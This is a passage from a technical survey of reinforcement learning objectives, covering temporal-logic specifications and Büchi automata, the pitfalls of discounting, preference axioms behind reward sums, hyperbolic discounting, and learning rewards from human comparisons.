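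### From a formula to a reward

The robot's location doesn't show whether it has ever been in the stairwell. To track this, a program converts the formula into an automaton, a machine with a few states that runs alongside the environment and changes state according to what is true at each step. The table shows the automaton for the charger task.

| Automaton state | Robot at the charger | Robot in the stairwell | Robot elsewhere |
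|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | charged | failed | waiting |
| charged | charged | failed | waiting |
| failed | failed | failed | failed |

The robot satisfies the formula if the automaton enters the "charged" state infinitely often. Such a state is called accepting, and an automaton with this rule is a Büchi automaton. The robot's location and the automaton's state together form the state of an ordinary Markov decision process. The simplest reward is 1 for each step into an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

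Some formulas also require the agent to make a choice. Voloshin, Verma and Yue (2023), in *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay*, give the example of eventually reaching a zone and staying there. The agent chooses when to move the automaton into an accepting state, and if the agent is ever outside the zone after that, the automaton fails permanently.

An objective is omega-regular if some Büchi automaton, possibly a nondeterministic one, accepts exactly the sequences that satisfy it. Every LTL formula defines an omega-regular objective, but LTL cannot express all omega-regular objectives. For example, no LTL formula can require the robot to be at the charger on every second step while allowing it to be anywhere on the steps in between.

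### Why discounting favours risky policies

Suppose the robot can reach a nearby charger in 10 steps, with a one-in-five chance of falling down the stairs on the way, or a distant one in 100 steps with no risk. Once at a charger, it stays there and earns 1 per step. The distant charger satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the nearby one with probability 0.8. But at γ = 0.99 the nearby charger has an expected discounted return of 72 and the distant one only 37, so the agent chooses the nearby one. It chooses correctly only when γ is above 0.9975.

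Raising γ doesn't always help, though. Voloshin and colleagues compare a reliable action, after which the agent is in an accepting state on every second step, with a risky one that succeeds with probability α and then keeps the agent in an accepting state on every step. Their discounted returns are

1/(1−γ²) for the reliable action and α/(1−γ) for the risky one.

With α = 0.9 and γ = 0.99, these are 50 and 90. The risky action also has the higher long-run average, 0.9 compared with 0.5, because this reward depends on how often the agent visits accepting states, while the formula requires only that the visits never stop. Voloshin and colleagues write that the agent takes the risk at any γ if α is between 0.5 and 1. By their own formula, it does so only if γ is above 1/α − 1, which is 0.11 for α = 0.9 and 0.67 for α = 0.6. The flaw is therefore worst at high values of γ, which are normally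 used to make agents less short-sighted.

### No discounted reward works everywhere

Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that no discounted reward can solve the problem in general, even for the simple objective of eventually reaching a goal. The result holds even if the reward depends on the agent's history through a reward machine, an automaton that gives out rewards. It assumes that the designer knows the states and actions but has to fix the rewards and γ without knowing the transition probabilities.

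The proof uses an agent with two actions. Suppose action A leads straight to the goal and action B leads to a waiting room that the agent never leaves. Any correct reward must then give A a higher discounted return by some margin. Now suppose that A has a small chance of failing permanently, and that an agent in the waiting room has a tiny chance of moving to the goal on each step. B is the best action in this case, because it is certain to reach the goal eventually. But the wait is so long that B's discounted return is almost the same as if the agent stayed in the room forever, so A's return is still higher.

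For example, suppose A fails one time in ten and the door opens on one step in 1,000. With γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 for arriving, A is worth about 0.9 and B about 0.09. A higher γ would fix this case, but not one in which the door opens even more rarely.

Average reward can handle this objective. If the agent earns 1 on every step after it first reaches the goal, its average reward equals its probability of getting there. But Alur and colleagues show that average reward fails for "visit the charger infinitely often" if the reward machine takes only labels such as "charger" and "stairwell" as input. A reliable policy may visit the charger so rarely that the visits hardly affect its average, and a risky policy that visits often then scores higher. They left open whether a reward machine built for a particular environment's states and actions could succeed.

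### What finite data can guarantee

Discounted problems allow a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee, which means that with high probability the learner has a nearly optimal policy after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the problem and the desired accuracy and confidence. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula allows such a guarantee if and only if it is finitary, which means that one can always tell within some fixed number of steps whether the agent has satisfied it. "Reach the charger within 100 steps" is finitary, but the formula for the charger task is not.

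Their argument uses two environments that look alike. In both, a robot stands in a room with two buttons. In one, the left button can open a door to the charger and the right button a door to the stairwell, and in the other the buttons are swapped. Each press opens the button's door with probability p and otherwise does nothing. Until a door opens, the robot has no evidence about which environment it is in, but if it keeps pressing the wrong button, it is certain to end up in the stairwell.

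To find a good policy with probability at least 1−δ in both environments, the learner needs at least

log(2δ) / log(1−p)

samples. For δ = 0.1 this is about 1,600 when p is 0.001 and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Because p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that isn't finitary. Each one has a repeating pattern of events whose outcome can still be reversed after any number of repetitions, just as one step into the stairwell cancels any number of visits to the charger.

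A discounting agent avoids this difficulty only because it has a different objective. With γ = 0.99 and p = 0.0001, a reward of 1 behind the door is worth less than 0.01, so choosing the wrong button barely reduces the agent's return.

Alur and colleagues independently prove that PAC guarantees are impossible for safety objectives such as "never enter the stairwell", because a tiny change in the environment can completely change the probability of success. A robot parked at the top of the stairs stays safe forever with probability 1 if it never slips, but with probability 0 if it has a one-in-a-million chance of slipping at each time step. No finite amount of data can rule out such a small chance.

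Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms on the two-button task, with p between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples the algorithms needed for a 90% chance of learning a nearly optimal policy rose steeply as p fell.

A designer who knows a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities can recover a guarantee. Another option is to choose a finitary objective, such as charging at least once in every 100 steps and staying out of the stairwell for the first 10,000 steps. This may suit a real robot better, because the original formula allows the gaps between charges to grow without limit, which would drain any battery.

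### Translation to average reward

The PAC results don't rule out algorithms that find the best policy eventually, with no bound on how long it takes. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le et al., 2024) gives such an algorithm for all omega-regular objectives. It translates the objective into an average reward so that every policy with the highest average reward also has the highest probability of satisfying the objective.

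The reward has to depend on past moves. In one example, a car must visit a petrol station exactly once. If each reward depends only on the current move, a car that visits once and then drives around forever has the same average reward as one that never visits. A reward machine can distinguish them because it counts visits and gives a reward of 1 per step only while the count is one.

For the general case, suppose first that the designer knows which transitions are possible but not their probabilities. The designer can then find groups of states in which the agent can stay forever while satisfying the objective. The reward machine prescribes one action for each state in these groups. It gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent spends in them, but once the agent departs from a prescribed action, it gives no reward from then on. An agent that visits an accepting state on every second step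 now earns as much as one that visits on every step. In Voloshin and colleagues' example, the average reward is therefore 1 for the reliable action and 0.9 for the risky one, equal to their probabilities of success.

If the designer doesn't know which transitions are possible, the machine has to record every transition the agent has made and update the groups whenever the agent makes a new one. This takes a lot of memory. With 10 locations, two actions and an automaton with three states, there are up to 600 transitions and so up to 2⁶⁰⁰ different records. If the designer knows the possible transitions, the machine needs only about as many states as the automaton.

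Learning is also harder than in an ordinary average-reward problem. The car can't undo a second visit to the petrol station, so the combined problem is usually multichain, and the standard average-reward learning rules don't apply. Le and colleagues instead solve a series of discounted problems, using γ only as a setting of the algorithm. In round k, they set γ to 1−1/k and look for a policy within 1/k of the best discounted value, with a failure probability of at most 1/k². These probabilities have a finite sum, so with probability 1 only finitely many rounds fail, and after some round every policy the algorithm returns is optimal.

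The agent can't tell when it has reached that round. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (2026) criticises the proof because its discount factors are unrelated to the original problem and so give no insight into when the policy becomes optimal. The paper proposes learning directly how to reach a goal, since any algorithm that eventually succeeds at this can be extended to all omega-regular objectives.

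### Objectives that no finite history can violate

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2026) uses a much smaller reward machine but covers fewer objectives. It requires each objective to have a property called absolute liveness, which means that a successful sequence stays successful when any finite stretch of behaviour is added to its start. "Visit the charger again and again" has this property, but "never enter the stairwell" does not. A designer could weaken the second requirement to "eventually stop entering the stairwell". This might be acceptable for a robot that can climb back out, but not for one that breaks when it falls.

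They also assume that the agent can reach any state of the environment from any other. The best achievable probability of success is then either 0 or 1, so a reward of 1 for each accepting step no longer makes the agent accept a lower probability of success in order to visit accepting states more often.

The automaton can still get stuck. If the objective is to end up either always at the charger or always away from it, the automaton may commit irreversibly to one alternative. Kazemi and colleagues therefore give the agent an extra action, which incurs a penalty and returns the automaton to its initial state without moving the robot. If the penalty is large enough, Differential Q-learning, the average-reward method described earlier, then converges to a policy with the highest probability of success.

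How large the reset penalty must be depends on the environment. If a policy resets the automaton once every 100 steps and earns 1 on each of the other 99, its average reward is positive unless the penalty is at least 99. In the experiments, a penalty of 1 was enough for most tasks, but one task used 150. The engineer therefore has to choose the penalty without knowing the threshold, much as with the discount factor γ.

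Kazemi and colleagues compared their method with two earlier ones that use discounted Q-learning. In experiments where the environment never reset, they tried 200 random combinations of settings for each method on each task, training for 10 million steps with each combination. The new method satisfied the objective with probability 1 under some combinations on every task, while on many tasks the earlier methods failed under all of them.

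They then let the earlier methods restart from the initial state at regular intervals and tuned every method by hand. The new method, still without restarts, learned fastest on three of ten tasks, tied on one and was slower than at least one of the others on six. On the two largest tasks, it took 16.4 and 6.1 seconds, compared with 3.1 and 2.3 for the faster of the earlier methods. The new method's main advantage is therefore that it can learn without restarts. Some of that advantage may come from the extra action rather than from average reward, since the comparison didn't include a discounted method with the same action.

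### Discounting only on progress

Voloshin and colleagues keep a discount factor but apply it only on steps when the automaton is in an accepting state. Under this rule, called eventual discounting, the first accepting visit is worth 1, the second γ and the third γ², however many steps separate them. Every successful run is therefore worth 1/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the reliable action in their example is worth 100 and the risky one 90, so the agent correctly chooses the reliable one. It also chooses the distant charger, worth 100, over the nearby one, worth 80.

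The remaining problem is runs that visit accepting states many times before failing. Let m be the largest expected number of such visits in failed runs under any policy. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the agent's probability of success falls short of the best by at most

2m log(1/γ).

At γ = 0.99, the limit is about 0.2 when m is 10 and about 20 when m is 1,000. A limit of 20 guarantees nothing, and lowering it to 0.02 requires a γ of around 0.99999.

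When m is large, maximizing discounted return can favor a policy that is much less likely to succeed. Suppose a charger stands so close to the stairs that the robot has a one-in-1,000 chance of falling after each visit. If the robot keeps using this charger, it is certain to fall eventually, so its probability of success is 0. But at γ = 0.99 this policy has a value of about 91, slightly more than a policy that succeeds with probability 0.9. With finitely many states and actions, m is finite and a high enough γ prevents such mistakes, but the γ required depends on the unknown environment.

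The experiments test a way to get more training data from each step, similar to the relabelling of goals in the previous section, rather than eventual discounting itself. Because the program has access to the automaton, it can copy each step and calculate what would have happened from every other automaton state. A guard robot can then learn to go from the first room to the second before it has completed the whole round. The copies sped up learning in every environment except a driving simulator.

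Voloshin and colleagues had no way to calculate the probability of success in the continuous environments, so they could judge the final policies only by watching their behaviour. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes it as an open problem to provide guarantees for LTL objectives with continuous states and actions.

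## Which preferences a discounted sum can represent

Alur and colleagues proved that discounted rewards cannot stand in for every logical formula. A further question is whether someone who can consistently compare any two courses of events must have preferences that fit a discounted sum of rewards with a fixed γ.

If there is no uncertainty, a discounted sum can represent any preferences that satisfy some fairly mild assumptions. In 1960 the economist Tjalling Koopmans assumed impatience, a preference for getting good things sooner, and stationarity, which means that choices depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that these axioms imply a single discount factor between 0 and 1. Economists therefore treat the discount factor as a fact about a person's preferences. But agents rarely know exactly what their actions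 will do, so a theory for them also has to cover gambles.

### Consistent choices between gambles

In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for such choices:

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the person prefers one or is indifferent. Someone can like an apple and a banana equally, but can't have no view at all.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate also prefers an apple to chocolate.
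- Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana also prefers a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to one between a banana and chocolate.
- Continuity: if the banana ranks between the other two, some gamble between an apple and chocolate is exactly as good as a banana for certain.

A person satisfies all four if and only if each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the choices unchanged. The theorem doesn't involve time. If the outcomes are whole histories, each history has a utility, but this utility needn't be a sum of rewards for separate steps.

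### A discount that depends on state and action

Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, applies a version of these axioms to pairs of a starting state and a policy, and adds three more. The first is that two policies are equally good if they lead to identical behaviour from the starting state. The second, dynamic consistency, is that a person who prefers one plan to another for the time after an action still prefers it once the agent has taken that action. The third is that the utility of following a policy for n steps and then switching to another approaches the utility of never switching as n grows.

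These seven axioms lead to a Bellman equation with a variable discount:

U(s, a) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) Σ p(s′ | s, a) U(s′),

where U(s, a) is the utility of taking action a in state s and then following a given policy, and U(s′) is the utility of following that policy from s′. The proof compares how the person ranks later policies before and after the action. Dynamic consistency makes the two rankings agree, even for gambles between policies, so the two sets of utilities can differ only by a constant and a positive multiplier. The constant is R(s, a) and the multiplier is Γ(s, a). Nothing in the argument forces the multiplier to be the same for every state and action.

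Pitis gives an example of preferences that no fixed γ can represent. A walker follows the side of a cliff forever on one of three parallel paths, and can drop down one path at a time but never climb back up.

| Start | Plan | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| high path | drop to the middle, then to the low path | 70 |
| high path | stay for one step, then do the same | 60 |
| high path | stay forever | 50 |
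| middle path | drop to the low path | 80 |
| middle path | stay for one step, then drop | 70 |
| middle path | stay forever | 0 |
| low path | stay forever | 100 |

On both upper paths, waiting one step before dropping lowers the value by 10. With a fixed γ, and rewards that depend only on the path and the action, each further step of waiting lowers it by γ times as much as the step before. On either path, never dropping would therefore be worth 10/(1−γ) less than dropping immediately, and staying on the middle path forever would always be worth 10 more than staying on the high one. At γ = 0.9, staying on the middle path would be worth −20 and staying on the high path −30, but the walker values them at 0 and 50 respectively.

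A variable discount solves the problem. Pitis sets Γ at 0.5 for staying on the high path, 0.875 for staying on the middle path and 0.9 for everything else. The discounted sum for never dropping is then 10/0.5 = 20 on the high path and 10/0.125 = 80 on the middle path, as in the table.

Γ can even exceed 1. Suppose a walker tries to stay on the high path but trips half the time, sliding to the middle path and then dropping to the low one. If staying high gives a reward of 25, Γ is 1.2, and the utility after tripping is 80, the plan's utility satisfies U = 25 + 1.2(0.5U + 0.5 × 80), so U = 182.5. The utility is finite because the chance of still being on the high path halves at each step, faster than Γ increases the weight on later rewards. Earlier theories ruled out factors above 1 by requiring a finite utility for every conceivable sequence, including one in which the walker never trips.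 Pitis replies that an agent doesn't need preferences about sequences that can't happen.

Economists also use variable discount factors. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026) describes a generalisation by Stachurski and Zhang in which the factor depends on the state, with applications to asset prices and interest rates.

### Fixed discounting for the best policy

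Pitis also proves that a fixed γ is enough to describe optimal behaviour. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, exactly one reward function gives every state and action the same value under optimal behaviour as its true utility. Writing U* for these best achievable utilities, the reward is

R(s, a) = U*(s, a) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) U*(s′).

For the cliff at γ = 0.9, this gives rewards of −2 for dropping from the high path, −10 for dropping from the middle path and 10 for staying low. The reward is −3 for staying high and −2 for staying in the middle. An agent with these rewards correctly heads straight for the low path.

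But the designer has to know the best achievable utilities to calculate the rewards, and finding them is most of the agent's job. The rewards can also rank suboptimal policies wrongly. Suppose the agent hasn't learned that it can drop from the middle path. It will then prefer moving to the middle and staying there, worth −20 under these rewards, to staying high, worth −30. By Pitis's utilities, this choice lowers the utility from 50 to −2. The ranking of suboptimal policies matters a great deal in large problems, because agents seldom find the best policy.

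### The reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out which preferences make it true. They start from preferences between gambles over finite histories of observations and actions. They count one policy as at least as good as another if, at every step from some point onwards, its gamble over the histories so far is at least as good as the other's.

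The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms already guarantee a reward, namely the change in utility at each step, but that reward may depend on the entire history. Bowling and colleagues add an axiom about time to get a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action. Under this axiom, putting the same step x before two histories, A and B, must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(x), from 0 to 1, that depends on x but not on A or B.

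They express this strength through gambles. The person must be indifferent between

- x followed by A with probability 1/(1+γ(x)), and otherwise B, and
- x followed by B with probability 1/(1+γ(x)), and otherwise A.

If γ(x) = 1, these are fair coin tosses, and the person doesn't mind whether x delays the better history or the worse one. If γ(x) = 0.9, the probabilities are 10/19 and 9/19. In that case, if A is worth 10, B is worth 0 and x gives a reward of 1, both gambles have an expected utility of 100/19.

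Preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if some reward r(x) and discount γ(x) give utilities of the form

u(x followed by h) = r(x) + γ(x) u(h)

for every history h. The familiar objectives are special cases:

| Discount | Objective |
|---|---|
| the same γ below 1 on every step | discounted return |
| 0 on the step that ends an episode, 1 on all others | total reward per episode |
| 1 on every step | undiscounted total, which favours the higher average reward |

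The last case works because a policy with a higher average reward eventually has the higher total, however much less it earned early on. The match with average reward isn't exact, because policies with equal averages are ranked by differential value when those values are well defined.

The rule also leaves some policies unranked. If one policy repeatedly earns rewards of 1, 0 and another repeatedly earns 0, 2, 0, 0, both average 0.5 per step, but which one has the higher total reward keeps changing. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) call this way of comparing policies natural but "just one choice".

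### Premises that critics reject

Anyone who dislikes variable totals could challenge the fifth axiom. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. To keep its total at 1 either way, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so the value of the second reward depends on the first. Including the first reward in the state makes it possible to reward this behaviour.

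Preferences that violate independence are harder to represent. Suppose a taxi company wants the highest expected earnings with at most a 1% chance of an accident. Route A earns 10 at no risk and route B earns 20 at a 2% risk, so the company chooses A. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the taxi drives. Route B then has a 1% risk and expected earnings of 10, while A has expected earnings of only 5, so the company chooses B. Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this kind can violate both independence and continuity. A longer memory doesn't help, because maximising an expected sum of rewards always satisfies independence, even if the rewards depend on the whole history.

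Completeness is also debatable, since some people think that values such as justice and mercy can't be compared. But independence is probably the axiom that matters most in engineering, where limits on risk are common. Accepting all five axioms still gives no reason to use the same γ on every step.

### Tasks that no reward on the current state can express

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) define a task as a set of acceptable policies and ask whether some reward makes all of them better than every other policy. The reward may depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones. They prove that no such reward exists for some tasks, such as always moving in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is.

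The plant that alternates between day and night shows why. Suppose the task is to use one setting by day and the other at night, in either combination. Write AB for using A by day and B at night. A policy's value is the sum of what its day setting earns and what its night setting earns, each suitably discounted, so

V(AB) + V(BA) = V(AA) + V(BB).

The returns of the two acceptable policies have the same total as those of the two unacceptable ones, because both totals contain the same four amounts. No choice of rewards and γ can therefore make both acceptable policies better than both unacceptable ones. If the state also included the previous setting, the designer could reward each change.

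This limitation matters only if the designer wants to leave the choice open. Rewarding A by day and B at night produces acceptable behaviour, but it ranks B by day and A at night as the worst of the four combinations.

Abel and colleagues also give a polynomial-time algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. They applied it to random tasks in small environments, mostly with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward, and the share of such tasks rose as the acceptable policies became less alike. The designer also needs to know the environment, because a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

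### Optimising preferences directly

An agent could also work directly from preferences. *Conditions on Preference Relations that Guarantee the Existence of Optimal Policies* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and Precup, 2023) considers tasks with a fixed number of steps and a ranking of all gambles over complete histories. A policy is optimal if it leads to the most preferred gamble from every history the agent could reach.

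Completeness and transitivity aren't enough to guarantee that such a policy exists. In one counterexample, the designer initially wants the agent to avoid an action, but to take it if a particular event occurs. The plan that is best at the start is then no longer best after the event.

Adding a weak form of independence solves this. It requires that mixing two gambles with the same third one never reverses a preference between them, though it may turn the preference into indifference. The agent can then plan backwards from the last step, choosing at each history the action that leads to the most preferred gamble. This is the Bellman equation with preferences in place of numerical values, and it doesn't require continuity.

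Some objectives meet this condition even though no reward can express them. A designer might rank plans by safety and use speed only to break ties. Another might rank every plan with some chance of disaster below every plan with none, and compare the risky plans only by how likely disaster is. The taxi company's objective doesn't meet the condition, because mixing reverses the company's preference.

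Colaço Carr and colleagues developed this theory because existing guarantees for learning from human comparisons assume an underlying reward. Its practical gain over rewards may be small. With finitely many histories and actions, a large enough weight on safety leads to the same best policy as the tie-breaking rule, though the weight needed depends on the environment. The theory also doesn't cover continuing tasks, and it guarantees that an optimal policy exists without giving a way to learn it from experience.

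### Hyperbolic discounting

People often violate these axioms. In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019) cite evidence that humans, monkeys, rats and pigeons discount hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward delayed by t has weight 1/(1+kt) for some positive k. This weight falls steeply at first and then levels off.

This makes people change their minds. Many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. With k = 0.2 per day, tomorrow's $1.1 million is worth about $917,000 today, so the person takes the million. A year ahead, one more day barely reduces the value, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 365, the choice is again between today and tomorrow, so the person takes the $1 million instead. This violates dynamic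 consistency. It also violates the axiom about time that Bowling and colleagues added, because putting 365 uneventful days before both options reverses the preference.

Such reversals don't prove that people discount hyperbolically. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) accounts for them with a model in which people's patience varies at random.

Fedus and colleagues build on an explanation by the biologist Peter Sozou. If the agent faces a known, constant risk of losing a reward before collecting it, the right discount is γᵗ, as in the first section. If the agent doesn't know how large the risk is, it should average γᵗ over the possible values. For one natural choice of probabilities, this average is exactly 1/(1+kt).

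However, this justifies only the original plan. An agent that changes its mind after surviving 365 days ignores evidence that the risk is probably low. With k = 0.2, its chance of surviving one more day is now 74/74.2, or about 99.7%, so waiting for the extra $100,000 is still right.

### Learning with many discount factors

A hyperbolic weight doesn't fit the ordinary Bellman equation, but it is a weighted average of exponential ones. For k = 1, the average of γᵗ over all γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(1+t). Fedus and colleagues therefore train one network to estimate action values for several discount factors at once, each by ordinary Q-learning, and take a weighted sum of the estimates.

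They first tried this on a choice between paths, where the i-th path takes i² steps and gives a reward of i. In each episode the agent faces an unknown risk of dying per step. When the assumed distribution of risks was correct, the mean squared error of the estimated path values was 0.002, compared with at least 0.566 for agents with a single γ. An agent with γ = 0.975 still chose the right path, but it would value a reward of 10 after 100 steps at 0.80, less than half its true value of 1.67. When they drew the risks from a different distribution, the advantage almost disappeared, with an error of 0.235 compared with 0.266 for a single γ.

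The hyperbolic agent beat Rainbow, a strong version of DQN, on 14 of 19 Atari games. But an agent that learned values for many discount factors and acted on only one of them did nearly as well. The benefit therefore seems to come from the extra learning targets, which may improve the network's internal representation, and not from choosing actions by hyperbolic discounting.

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, point out that Fedus and colleagues used the same policy at every step, as if the delay always started from zero. A consistent hyperbolic agent must track time. With k = 1, the weight falls by 50% over the first step but by only about 10% over the tenth, so the best action in a given state can depend on when the agent gets there. A version with time-dependent policies performed better, including on Atari games. Their basic method needs a known final step, because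 the discount from one step to the next approaches 1 and the usual contraction argument fails.

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes an agent that learns how much weight to give each of ten discount factors in each state. It adjusts the weights to reduce a temporal-difference error with γ = 1, so the objective is the undiscounted total reward and the ten discount factors are only settings of the learning algorithm. Over three grid tasks in a row, the agent scored close to an agent using the best single γ for each task. In the third task, it always learned to collect a large reward before that reward disappeared, but it collected the small ones less reliably. In five of the ten runs on that task, it gave most weight to discount factors that did poorly on their own. The experimenters reset exploration and chose a new learning rate at each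 change of task, so the agent didn't have to detect the changes itself.

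## Learning the objective from human comparisons

Every objective so far requires somebody to write down a reward, a goal or a formula. People can often recognise good behaviour that they couldn't specify in these ways, such as a robot doing a clean backflip. An agent can instead learn the objective from people's choices between short segments of its behaviour.

### From choices to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled this idea up to neural networks. Their system runs four processes side by side:

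1. The agent acts, and a program picks pairs of segments from the recordings.
2. A person watches each pair as video clips one to two seconds long and chooses the better one, declares a tie or skips the pair.
3. A neural network learns to predict a reward for each step, so that the predictions explain the choices made so far.
4. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy on the predicted rewards.

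The third process needs a preference model, a formula for the probability that a person prefers one segment to another. Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the predicted rewards in the two segments, then

P(segment 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

The predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two clips' summed rewards. Suppose the network predicts rewards of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.7 for the three steps of one clip and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 for those of another. The sums are 2 and 1, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is e²/(e² + e), or about 73%.

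Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the person's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the person picks the first clip and 1.31 if they pick the second. Training raises the predicted rewards in the chosen clip and lowers those in the other, with larger changes when the network had given that choice a low probability. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which lowers the predicted chance of picking the first clip from 73% to about 71% and keeps a single careless answer from having too much influence.

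On eight simulated robot tasks, agents trained on 700 human choices per task nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 1,400 choices from a program that always picked the clip with more true reward, agents did slightly better than those trained on the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward gave more guidance at intermediate steps.

Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human choices per game. The agent learned a lot on most games but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. On the racing game Enduro, it beat an agent trained by the same algorithm on the game's score, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. Each result with human choices comes from a single run. The method also taught a one-legged robot to do repeated backflips from 900 choices, which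 took less than an hour to collect.

People have to keep judging new behaviour as the agent improves. When the experimenters collected all the comparisons at the start, the network learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, the resulting agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to extremely long rallies.

### The discount factor that remains

Learning from human comparisons replaces the designer's reward function but doesn't remove the discount factor. Christiano and colleagues added up rewards within each clip without discounting, which assumes that the person comparing clips doesn't care when events happen within them. They then trained the policies with γ = 0.995 on the robot tasks and γ = 0.99 on Atari, which give effective horizons of 200 and 100 steps. Their stated aim was a high total reward, so γ was a setting of the algorithm and not part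 of the objective.

This mismatch is small within a clip. An Atari clip lasts 25 steps, and at γ = 0.99 the last reward still has 79% of the weight of the first. Over longer stretches, the mismatch can change the policy. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell et al., 2022) points out that the reward and the discount factor together determine the best policy, so changing one without the other will often change that policy.

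In the earlier task with two loops, for example, a person who watches both loops and doesn't discount prefers the right loop, which gives a later reward of 2, to the left loop, which gives an immediate reward of 1. The network can learn these rewards perfectly, but if the engineer then trains the policy with γ = 0.8, the agent will still go left forever.

The comparisons may not contain the information needed to choose γ. If each clip shows a single step, discounting has no effect on the comparison, and people with very different attitudes to delay would give the same answers. In the two-loop task, the learned rewards would again be 1 and 2, up to a constant. The agent would go left for any γ below 0.841 and right for any higher γ, and the data would give no reason to prefer one direction over the other.

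Suppose the person discounts with γ = 0.8, but the engineer fits the reward without discounting. The step that earns 2 is worth 2 to the person when it comes first in a clip, but only 0.82 when it comes fifth. No undiscounted reward fits both judgements, so the network learns a compromise, and the person may reject the policy that maximizes it.

Knox and colleagues suspect that the engineer should use the person's own γ both to fit the reward and to train the policy. But nobody can observe a person's γ, and people generally don't discount by a fixed factor per step. Knox and colleagues are therefore sceptical of assuming a γ below 1 when fitting the reward, except for people with special training, as in some financial work. They suggest trying hyperbolic discounting instead. They call this guidance speculative because nobody had yet studied discounting rigorously in this setting.

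### Judging rewards or judging decisions

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people judge a clip by the sum of the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues call this sum the partial return and argue that it leaves out the situation in which the clip ends, which people also care about. They propose that people instead judge a clip by its regret, meaning how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best possible behaviour.

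Write V*(s) for the value of state s under the best policy and Q*(s, a) for the value of taking action a there and behaving optimally afterwards. The regret of a segment is

regret = Σ [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)],

summed over its steps. The undiscounted form is enough here; with discounting, each step is also weighted by γ once per step of delay. An optimal action adds nothing to the sum and any other action adds the value it loses. The preference model keeps the Bradley–Terry form but puts minus the regret in place of the sum of rewards:

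| Preference model | Probability that segment 1 is preferred |
|---|---|
| Partial return | 1 / (1 + exp(R₂ − R₁)) |
| Regret | 1 / (1 + exp(regret₁ − regret₂)) |

If transitions are deterministic, a segment's regret equals V*(start) minus the sum of its rewards minus V*(end). Suppose a robot receives a reward of −1 on every step until it reaches a goal five steps away. In one segment it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away.

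| | Towards the goal | Away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards in the clip | −2 | −2 |
| Best value at the start | −5 | −5 |
| Best value at the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The partial-return model predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. The regret model predicts that they will choose the first clip 98% of the time, which seems much closer to what people would do.

The two models also differ when outcomes depend on luck. Suppose a safe action earns 0, while a risky one has an even chance of losing 10 or winning a prize. The risky action is better if the prize is 11 and worse if it is 9. Someone who always prefers the clip with more reward ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing in both cases, so their choices don't show which action is better. Someone who judges by regret prefers both risky clips to the safe one when the prize is 11, even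 the clip that shows a loss, and prefers the safe clip when the prize is 9.

Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret always determines a reward with the correct best policies, even if γ is unknown. Choices based on partial return can fail to do so when people answer without any randomness, as in the prize example, or when clips last one step, as in the two-loop task.

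Comparisons between equally long clips can also fail when episodes vary in length, because adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which clip scores higher. In the task with the robot and the goal, a reward of +1 per step fits these comparisons as well as −1 does, but an agent that earns +1 per step will avoid the goal forever to keep the episode going. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing variable-length episodes.

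### What people actually chose

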